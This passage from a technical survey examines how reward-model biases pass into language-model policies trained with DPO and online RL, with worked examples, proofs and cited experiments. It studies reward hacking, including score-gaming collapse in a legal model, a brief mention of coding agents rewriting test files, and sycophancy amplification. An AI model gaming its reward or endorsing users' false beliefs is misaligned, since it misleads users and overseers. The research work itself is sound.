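The last row matches the result of RL with the wrong score, although the reward model never scored $y_3$. If $y_1$ scored a point higher only because it was longer, the shift is also bias transfer. An unbiased reward model would have scored $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally, $\theta$ would have stayed at zero, and $y_3$ would have stayed at 33%. A fixed dataset therefore keeps out the reward model's errors on unsampled answers, but the policy can still extend an error on sampled answers to unsampled ones.

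### Policies that fit the pairs and leave the data

Xu and colleagues use a similar example to prove that DPO can end at policies PPO would never produce. Their reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never writes $y_3$. In their only pair, $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. A policy that writes $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_3$ 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. RL cannot reach this policy, because its optimum multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor, so the probability of $y_3$ stays at zero.

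This proof depends on a probability of zero, but a language model gives almost any answer some probability, however small. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also define DPO so that it excludes policies that write answers the reference model never writes. With the uniform reference model above, RL too can reach any share of $y_3$ if the reward model gives $y_3$ a suitable score. DPO and RL then have the same possible endpoints, but the reward model's score determines where RL ends, while DPO's endpoint depends on the starting point and on how the network generalizes.

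In their 2024 work on over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues give an example that does not require any answer to have zero probability. If the data compare $y_1$ and $y_2$ twice and each wins once, the DPO loss is smallest whenever the two answers are equally likely. A policy can therefore minimize the loss by splitting all its probability evenly between them, or by putting nearly all of it on a third answer, $y_3$, that appears in neither comparison and splitting the rest evenly.

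RL also has two corrections that offline DPO lacks. If the policy starts to write $y_3$ too often and the reward model scores it correctly, training on the next batches lowers its probability. The KL penalty also applies to $y_3$, because RL estimates the penalty on the policy's own answers. In DPO, beta affects the loss only through the answers in the pairs.

To test this, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on 8 prompts with 8 answers each, using pairs that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model fitted to the same pairs also scored some uncovered answers too high, but the KL penalty in PPO kept their probabilities low. The same kind of penalty was not enough in the three-answer example, where RL still put 84% on $y_3$ because the error in the score was large relative to beta.

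In their experiments with language models, the source of the answers mattered a lot. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on general instructions and then trained it on SafeRLHF, an existing set of safety comparisons. DPO raised the share of safe answers from 41.6% to only 55.4%, while PPO reached 99.5%. When they first fine-tuned the starting model on the safe answers in SafeRLHF, DPO reached 71.8%. They then had this second starting model write new answers and a reward model label them, which is the offline recipe described earlier, and one round of DPO reached 86.7%. Sampling from the reference model therefore made the answers much safer, but it did not make them more useful. The average usefulness score fell from −1.62 to −3.22, while PPO reached 4.47 from the same starting model.

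In a test on programming contest problems, the labels came from known correct and incorrect programs, so the comparison was free of reward model bias. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after fine-tuning, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. After one pass through the pairs, the DPO model solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless code. Since the labels were nearly perfect, the damage came from DPO and the mismatch between the pairs and the model's own programs.

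### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Developers often find that DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, including the one it is meant to favour. Part of this decline is harmless. For answers drawn from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

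which is never positive. Any policy that moves away from the reference model must therefore make the reference model's own answers less likely on average, and this holds for RL as well. Rafailov and colleagues apply the formula to preferred answers, because developers often fine-tune the reference model on those answers before running DPO. In their experiments, quality first rose as the probability of the preferred answers fell, and then dropped once the fall had gone far enough. They conclude that some decline is necessary for improvement.

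The harm depends on where the lost probability goes. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) study a policy that draws each word independently from the same distribution in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They prove that DPO on a single pair shifts this policy's probability towards a text that repeats the one word that most distinguishes the winner from the loser.

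A small example shows what this could do with a bias for lists. Suppose the vocabulary has four items: two ordinary words, a bullet mark and a comma. The policy writes three items and starts with equal probabilities, so every sequence has a probability of 1.6%. The winner contains both words and a bullet, and the loser contains both words and a comma. DPO raises the bullet's logit by $t$, lowers the comma's by the same amount, and leaves the logits of the two words unchanged.

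| $t$ | Gap in implicit reward | Probability of the winner | Probability of three bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 75% |

If the reward model's scores differ by 1 and the labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, training stops at $t = 0.5$ and the winner becomes slightly more likely. With winner-takes-all labels, $t$ keeps growing until training ends. The policy then puts most of its probability on a string of bullets. No reward model scored that string, and one with a mild bias toward lists might well give it a low score. A real language model uses word order and would not collapse this easily, but the same pressure acts on any parameters the answers share.

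Fisch and colleagues also show that this problem can occur with more flexible policies. If each answer has its own parameter and no answer appears as both a winner and a loser, a policy minimizes the DPO loss whenever it gives every loser zero probability and every winner any probability above zero. Such a policy may almost never write the winners.

These solutions exist, but training may not reach them. With separate logits and a single pair, gradient descent raises the winner's probability at every step, as in the three-answer example. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tracked training in a small shared network with 4 prompts and 10 answers, of which 4 were winners, 4 were losers and 2 never appeared in the pairs. The winners became more likely at first. Later in the 2,000 passes through the data, the winners and losers both became less likely and the two unseen answers became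 more likely.

Yan and colleagues explain this by comparing the gradients of the loss with respect to the winner's and loser's probabilities. The loser's gradient is larger by the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's. If the winner has a probability of 0.3 and the loser 0.003, the loser's gradient is 100 times as large, so training mostly suppresses losers, and winners with similar wording become less likely too. The effect was mild when the starting policy already gave both kinds of answer a probability of 0.12, as it would if developers had sampled the pairs from it. The probability of the best answer then peaked at about 0.6, and little probability went to the unseen answers. Sampling from the reference model therefore reduces the problem, although Yan and colleagues designed the toy model to exaggerate it.

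### Over-optimization without a reward model in the loop

If an online policy over-optimizes only because it keeps finding answers that the reward model over-scores, offline training should avoid the problem. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss falls to zero once the preferred answer leads by a fixed margin. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of beta for each combination of method and model size. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

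All three methods over-optimized, with win rates that rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. Most runs that allowed a large KL divergence reached their best win rate in the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. A developer who trains for a full pass, as is common, would miss the best version of these models unless they evaluated them during training.

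Model size and the choice of loss both affected over-optimization. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This fits the bullet example above, since IPO does not keep widening the gap.

They also fitted a curve that earlier researchers had used for over-optimization in RL:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

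Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows this formula. The similar shape does not show that the causes are the same, because these runs had no separate reward model to exploit.

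Length explains some of the decline. When the researchers regressed the implicit reward of each policy's own answers on answer length, length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in runs that allowed less KL divergence. A weaker network thus relies more on the simplest trait that separates winners from losers, as the one-parameter policy did above. The length penalty from Park and colleagues did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse in some runs, so removing one known bias from the loss does not fix the underlying problem of uncovered answers.

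This experiment used human labels, so it does not measure how much of a reward model's bias transfers to the policy. It does show that over-optimization can occur even when no reward model scores the policy's new answers.

### How well the implicit reward generalizes

The trained policy's implicit reward determines how the policy treats answers outside the pairs, so the reward's accuracy on unfamiliar answers matters. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this accuracy with that of an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. They measured how often each reward ranked the preferred answer first, using three training sets and three starting models with 2 or 7 billion parameters.

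On held-out pairs from the training source, the two performed about equally, with the ordinary reward model winning 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other sources, it won more than 90%. Its accuracy lead in these out-of-distribution settings averaged 3 percentage points, with a maximum of 7. The pattern held when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when they changed only the model that wrote the answers.

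The 3-point gap is small but consistent. In the offline recipe the reward model supplies the labels, so DPO learns an approximation of the reward model's preferences, and that approximation gets worse on new kinds of answers. This loss of accuracy does not show whether the policy will overuse lists, since two rewards with equal accuracy can be wrong in different directions. Rafailov and colleagues also found no clear relationship, for models of a given size, between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the quality of the policy's answers.

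### Penalizing answers that the reference model rarely writes

One family of remedies tries to make the policy cautious about answers for which there is little evidence. Huang and colleagues measure the evidence with a coverage coefficient:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The reference model has a coefficient of 1. Suppose a policy always writes an answer that the reference model gives with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Its coefficient is 1,000, and developers would need about 10,000 samples from the reference model to see that answer ten times, but its KL divergence is only $\log 1000 = 6.9$. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio, while the data needed grows with the ratio itself.

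Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals $(C^\pi-1)/2$. It replaces the implicit reward $\beta\log z$ in the DPO loss with $\beta(z + \log z)$, where $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and caps the gap between two answers in the loss.

The effect on rare answers is large. Suppose an answer has a reference probability of 1 in 1,000 and the reward model over-scores it by 1 point relative to every other answer. With a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy writes this answer 96% of the time under the KL penalty alone and 0.9% of the time under both penalties. Common answers get much less protection. In the three-answer example, RL with both penalties and the wrong score of 3 still puts 62% on $y_3$, since the reference model gives $y_3$ a third of its probability.

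Huang and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the method's policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. Theorists call this coverage condition single-policy concentrability. The amount of data DPO needs can instead depend on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent. The proof assumes that the developers sampled both answers in each pair from the reference model, that the labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, that the network can represent the best policy, and that the implicit rewards stay within a fixed range. The error bound grows exponentially with the range of the true scores. For scores from 0 to 5, it includes a factor of about 22,000, so the guarantee is not very informative for datasets of ordinary size.

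The sampling assumption matters most for uncovered answers. In the three-answer example, the new loss also depends only on $y_1$ and $y_2$, so it can't determine the share of $y_3$. The guarantee relies on fair sampling from the reference model, which would soon have produced $y_3$. Huang and colleagues also show that another popular fix, adding a fine-tuning loss to DPO, does not have the same guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, which is not the case for language models.

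For bias transfer, the more serious limit is that this theorem defines "good" by the labels, so if a reward model with a list bonus supplies them, the guarantee applies to the biased score. In the list example from the previous section, where the reference model uses lists 20% of the time, the optimal list rate with both penalties is 29% instead of 40%. The penalty lowers the rate because it restrains every change, much as raising beta to about 2.1 would, not because it separates the list bonus from real quality.

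### Discounting labels with little evidence behind them

Sampling from the reference model is not always possible, because developers often reuse pairs that other models wrote. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study this case in *Sail into the Headwind* and distinguish two kinds of failure, which they call reward hacking. In Type I, a bad answer that is rare in the data happens to win, and the policy learns to write it. In Type II, a good answer that is rare in the data happens to lose, and training degrades a starting model that often wrote it.

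Chance results of this kind are common when labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that in some three-answer cases, DPO, IPO and chi-squared preference optimization (for some values of beta) all lose a fixed amount of quality with at least 10% probability. This happens even when the best answer is well covered and the best policy is close to the starting one. The result does not contradict Huang and colleagues' guarantee, because the pairs in these cases need not come from the starting model.

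Their remedy, POWER-DL, counters Type I by optimizing for the worst case over plausible rewards and using a weighted entropy term, so that well-covered answers have more influence than poorly covered ones. It counters Type II by updating the labels during training towards values at which the gradient vanishes, so that doubtful pairs stop changing the policy. In their tests it beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality. It also kept or improved the starting model's accuracy on school mathematics problems, whereas accuracy dropped sharply in some DPO runs.

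POWER-DL assumes that harmful labels are rare accidents. But a reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so more labelling cannot average out its errors. If it over-scores lists, lists will win in thousands of pairs, and a method that relies on well-covered answers will learn this bias too. POWER-DL should therefore help more with odd errors on rare answers than with steady biases on common ones.

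### Distilling the scores instead of the labels

A reward model can give DPO more than the name of the winner. Reward distillation, which Fisch and colleagues propose, trains the policy until the gap in its implicit reward matches the gap in the reward model's scores:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1) + r(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

The reward model still scores each answer only once, before training, and the rest is nearly the same as in DPO. Unlike in IPO, each pair has its own target.

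In the list example, this loss removes the distortion that winner-takes-all labels caused. The best fit on mixed pairs is the average score gap, which is exactly 1. The list rate is therefore 40% for any spread $s$, as in online RL, even for the simple policy that can change only its list rate.

Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation and RL have the same optimum if the data are diverse enough, so distillation then passes on as much of the bias as RL would. If the pairs include $y_3$, the policy learns its wrong score of 3 and writes that answer 84% of the time, but if they omit it, the loss again leaves its share undetermined.

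They therefore add a pessimistic version that uses a family of reward models and maximizes the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference model. Suppose one model in the family scores $y_3$ at 3 and another scores it at −1. Writing $y_3$ more often than the reference model does counts against the policy under the second model, and writing it less often counts against it under the first, so the best choice with beta at 1 leaves its share at 33%. If both models score $y_3$ at 3, the share returns to 84%. The method protects against an error only if at least one model in the family doesn't share it, and a bias in the shared training data could easily affect all of them.

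In their experiments, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased sets of comparisons and significantly better on biased ones. The pessimistic version did particularly well. A well-regularized reward model can therefore partly correct bias in the comparisons, but these results are less relevant when the reward model is the source of the bias.

### Training for the worst nearby dataset

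Distributionally robust DPO tries to handle poor coverage by minimizing the largest loss over a set of datasets that differ from the observed pairs by a limited amount. Versions of the method vary mainly in which differences they allow.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, allow three kinds at once: different proportions of user groups, different prompts, and flipped labels. The part for flipped labels adds a penalty on large implicit reward gaps. With $\rho$ for the largest share of labels that may be wrong, and $\rho$ between 0 and one half, the best gap is

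$$\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

which is 4.6 for a $\rho$ of 0.01 and 2.9 for 0.05. Like IPO's target, this keeps the gap finite but does not restore the size of the reward model's preference.

The tests used Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, with comparisons built from a dataset of emotional texts. With all three shifts applied together, Qwen trained with the method ranked 85.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 82.6% for ordinary DPO and 84.2% for WDPO, an earlier robust method. On Llama, ordinary DPO had a higher average accuracy than WDPO and Dr.DPO, another robust method, in every setting, so robustness to one kind of shift does not reliably help with others.

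A second test flipped the labels of some training pairs. TPO did best at high flipping rates when the flips targeted the pairs with the largest reward model gaps, which is closer to a systematic error than random flipping is. rDPO, a method designed for random label noise, did best when the flips were random.

These tests give limited evidence about uncovered answers. Jian and Yang keep the answer pairs fixed, so their worst case never includes an answer missing from the data, and their main measure is accuracy at ranking pairs rather than the traits of the policy's answers. A third test evaluated the trained policies' outputs. Its training data were the model's own answers, labelled by the reward model ArmoRM, as in the offline recipe. On an instruction-following benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.6 with the method's best setting and 75.4 with ordinary DPO, while most other benchmarks changed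 by about 1 point or less. Because ArmoRM labelled the data for both methods, these scores do not show whether either policy picked up less of ArmoRM's bias.

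## How online RL draws out a reward model's bias

In online RL a reward model's bias acts repeatedly, because each update changes the answers that the reward model scores next.

### One update, step by step

For each prompt, the algorithm turns the scores of $K$ answers from the current policy into advantages, which measure how much better an answer did than expected. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, write out the version known as RLOO, where the expectation is the average score of the other answers in the group:

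$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq j} r_i$$

GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. PPO subtracts the estimate of its second network. With $\omega_j$ for the ratio of an answer's new probability to its probability when the policy wrote it, the policy then maximizes

$$\min\big[\omega_j A_j,\; \mathrm{clip}(\omega_j,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_j\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

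Clipping removes any further gain once an update has raised an answer's probability by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, so the policy picks up the reward model's bias in small steps.

Suppose the reward model adds 1 point to any answer with a list, and the group has four answers. Each advantage below is an answer's score minus the group's average.

| Answer | True quality | Score with the bonus | Advantage without the bonus | Advantage with the bonus |
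|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, good | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Plain, weak | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| List, middling | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| List, poor | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The worst answer now gets the same push as the best one. In general, if a share $f$ of the group has lists and the bonus is $b$, each list answer gains $b(1-f)$ and each plain answer loses $bf$. The bonus has no effect when all or none of the answers have lists.

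A bonus of 2 would double these shifts, but DPO would still train on the same winners and losers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing beta by that constant. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore lead to different policies in online RL.

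GRPO keeps only part of this information, because it divides by the spread of the group's scores. If two list answers and two plain ones are equally good, the lists get an advantage of +1 and the plain answers −1, whether the reward model's bonus for lists is 0.01 or 1. In the earlier list example, GRPO with large groups would end at list rates of 24%, 38% and 61% for spreads of 4, 1 and 0.25. RL on raw scores ended at 40% each time and DPO at 25%, 44% and 99%, so GRPO distorts the list rate in the same way as DPO, but less.

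### The covariance rule

These updates lead toward the optimal policy $\pi_\lambda$, where $\lambda = 1/\beta$ and a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker pull toward the reference model. Each probability under $\pi_\lambda$ is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{\lambda r}$ and divided by $Z_\lambda$, the sum of the multiplied probabilities.

The derivative of $\log Z_\lambda$ with respect to $\lambda$ is the average score under $\pi_\lambda$, which gives

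$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\log\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]$$

An answer's probability grows when it scores above the current average. Now let $g$ measure a trait, for instance 1 for an answer with a list and 0 for one without. Its average changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}\big[g\,(r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(g,r)$$

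Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded trait. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, with frequency $p$, the covariance equals

$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the average score of answers with the trait minus the average score of answers without it. Both averages are over the current policy's answers. The table follows three traits with a constant $\Delta$ of 1.

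| $\lambda$ | Beta | Trait that starts at 20% | Trait that starts at 1% | Trait that starts at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 65% | 6.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 97% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 0% |

The common trait rises first because the policy already writes many answers with it and many without, so training can compare the scores of the two kinds. At the start, the common trait grows 16 times as fast as the rare one. The reward model would have to over-score the rare trait by 16 points for both to start at the same rate. Growth peaks when half the answers have the trait. At 97%, it has slowed to about a tenth of that peak because almost every answer already earns the bonus.

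A trait with zero probability stays at zero, and a very rare one may stay rare because a training run scores only so many answers. In a run of 15,000 answers, a trait that occurs once in 100,000 has a 14% chance of appearing at all, and its score has no effect until it appears. Updates on other answers can still make the trait likely enough to appear, because all answers share the same parameters. A policy whose answers lengthen a little with each update will eventually write answers of a length that the reference model almost never produced. If each word earns a fixed bonus, average length grows at a rate equal to that bonus times the variance of length, so it keeps growing as long as the answers differ in length.

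### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira and colleagues developed the rule to explain sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the user. Their exact result for the whole change, at any beta, is

$$p_{\text{after}} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ is its average over answers that correct the user. Agreement rises if and only if $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. With a large beta, this comes down to whether agreeing answers score higher on average.

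With a small beta, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, which can reverse the change in agreement. Suppose half of the reference model's answers agree with the user, and each of those scores 1. The other half are corrections, which score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 5. As beta decreases, agreement rises to 61% at a beta of 1.56, returns to 50% near 0.96, and falls to 3% at 0.5. If the scores are swapped, a few very high-scoring sycophantic answers increase agreement at a small beta, even though corrections score better on average. In both cases, a developer who compared only average scores would predict the wrong direction at a small beta.

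The score gap comes from the annotators' choices. If the Bradley-Terry model describes these choices exactly, the average gap equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can favour correction even when annotators prefer the agreeing answer most of the time. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where this happens because annotators reject a few agreeing answers very strongly.

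The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong answer or an unfounded challenge ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored 64 generated answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the model's first answer. The two kinds of answer came from different system instructions, and the experiment did not control for length or tone, so part of the gap may reflect style.

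The test of this prediction used best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. It multiplies each answer's probability by $nU^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. With $n$ at 16, the top answer gets a weight of 16 and a median answer about 0.0005. Sycophancy rose with $n$ on prompts where agreement had the higher average score and fell on the others. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, as DPO labels do, so the test supports the predicted direction of the change under RL but doesn't test its predicted size.

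They also compared a public model with a version trained with PPO from the same starting point, and the PPO version was more sycophantic. The comparison did not include a control policy trained on a score without the bias.

### Why quality peaks while the score keeps rising

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard account of over-optimization. It used a large reward model in place of human judgement to label comparisons, and fitted smaller reward models to the labels. It then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score as gold reward. In RL, gold reward followed $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the same curve to DPO. With best-of-$n$, gold reward followed $d\,(a - b\,d)$. The constants $a$ and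 $b$ differ between methods and between reward models. Gold reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for RL and at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$. Past the peak, the learned score kept rising while gold reward fell. Over-optimization was less severe with larger reward models.

The covariance rule accounts for the shape. Put gold reward in the place of the trait, and write the learned score as gold reward plus an error. Gold reward then changes at the rate

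$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\text{gold},\,\text{error})$$

measured on the current policy's answers. It peaks when the sum reaches zero, which requires that the answers the reward model over-scores most are also worse. If the over-scored trait does no harm and is unrelated to quality, the covariance is zero and gold reward never falls. A policy can then end up with a list in every answer without any sign of over-optimization, so a gold reward curve cannot by itself measure bias transfer.

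*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups cases of reward hacking by what the policy exploits, from surface traits such as length to test files that a coding agent can rewrite.

Theorists have also put a limit on how far the error can grow. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most

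$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\times\;\sqrt{\text{mean squared error on the reward model's training data}}$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's answers from that data. In the list example, the average over-scoring is 0.2 points when 20% of answers have lists and 0.97 points when 97% do, and the bound at that stage is also 0.97. The reward model's error on each answer has not changed. The policy simply writes the over-scored kind more often.

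One response is to keep updating the reward model. Huang, Xia and their co-workers feed it the policy's internal activations and retrain a small part of it at every step, which raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0% over plain RLOO. Each training pair consists of the answers that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, so the method should help it adapt as the policy produces new kinds of answers, but cannot correct a consistent bias toward lists.

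### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, ran an extreme version of the experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question from the LegalBench benchmark. The score came from a formula instead of a learned reward model. The formula counted citations, legal jargon and words, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and ignored whether the answer was right. The whole score was therefore bias, and its exact form was known.

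Over 476 updates and about 15,000 scored answers, the average score rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward, which gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero. There was a collapse that did not show up in the true reward, because guessing and not answering both earn about zero.

| Measured on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
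| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave a yes or no in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Length changed most relative to its spread although it had the lowest weight, probably because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group. Before training, few answers contained a citation or a jargon term, so in many groups of eight no answer had either. Rewards in those groups differed only because of length, and the division cancelled length's weight of 0.3. This matches the rule that features that already vary commonly among answers increase first.

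Answer length stopped growing when little variation in length remained. Training capped answers at 256 tokens, and they averaged 250 tokens over the second half of the run. Based on the reported confidence intervals, the standard deviation of length fell from about 61 words to about 24, which cut the variance by a factor of more than six.

Sahoo and Shenk interpret the outcome as a policy that avoids committing to an answer, and they prove that this is optimal when the score does not penalize abstaining. But the prompt asked for the yes or no at the end, so the token limit may have cut it off. They acknowledge that they would need a test at a higher limit to separate the two explanations. The run also used a single random seed. It shows how quickly GRPO can amplify over-scored traits, but a learned reward model partly rewards real quality, so it should do less damage.

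### KL penalties and early stopping

The legal run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02, but accuracy still fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 on a smaller test set of 84 questions. At step 45 the logged KL divergence was 0.007, so the penalty was about 0.00015, while the score had risen by 0.26 since step 15. A penalty this small has almost no effect until the policy has moved much further.

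An idealized version of training shows what a stronger one would do. Suppose each update maximizes the average score, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the previous policy. The last term keeps the step small, as clipping does. If the policy can reweight every answer separately, it always has the form $\pi_\lambda$, and $\lambda$ changes at each update by

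$$\lambda_{k+1} = \frac{\lambda_k + \eta}{1+\eta\beta}$$

Without a penalty, $\lambda$ grows by $\eta$ at every update and has no limit, whereas with a penalty it approaches $1/\beta$. For $\eta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 3.9 after 100 updates with the penalty and 5 without it. After 500 updates, it is 9.2 with the penalty and 25 without it.

Early stopping and the KL penalty therefore both stop the policy at a point on the same path. Two runs that stop at the same $\lambda$ have the same policy and the same rate of lists, whichever method was used. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar result with PPO. The penalty let the policy reach a higher learned score at a given KL divergence, but it did not improve gold reward at that divergence and worked much like early stopping. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

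Both methods also protect well against answers that the reference model almost never writes, but much less well against a steady preference for a format it often uses. Stopping at a $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the rare trait in the table above at 2.7%, but by then the common one has already doubled to 40%.

Common implementations weaken the penalty further. Tang and colleagues note that developers estimate it from the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of each sampled answer and often clip that ratio for stability. Suppose the limit is 5, beta is 0.1, and the reward model over-scores by 0.6 an answer that the reference model writes one time in a million. The exact penalty for always writing this answer would be 1.38, more than the 0.6 bonus. The clipped penalty is at most 0.5, so the policy now gains by always writing it.

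### Removing one bias can push training toward another

A developer who knows about a bias can subtract it from the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty for sycophancy. For each prompt where agreement would otherwise rise, it is

$$\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

points off every agreeing answer. In the list example the same formula gives exactly 1 point, the size of the bonus. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the result is the one closest to the uncorrected optimum. They have not tested it in training, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement.

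A correction of this kind also affects other traits. If the developer subtracts $c$ points for trait $i$, the covariance rule gives the growth rate of another trait $j$ as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g_j, r) - c\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_j, g_i)$$

When the two traits tend to exclude each other, the second covariance is negative, and penalising one makes the other grow faster. For example, hedging makes answers longer, so a penalty on length favours answers that sound sure. Unrelated traits can also grow if the developer trains to a fixed KL divergence, because reaching that divergence without the length bonus requires a larger $\lambda$.

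Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and produced it with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

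The runs without a penalty kept confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. How it did so is less certain. With the penalty, confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy dropped by 15 points, and some of that drop may come from shorter answers that leave out what the question needed.

Penalizing length could also make a model more sycophantic. Across 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described a personal conflict, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. By the covariance formula, a length penalty would push a model towards such answers. In the GRPO runs, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

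The usual checks can miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. RL compares answers to the same prompt, so training responds to the correlation within prompts.

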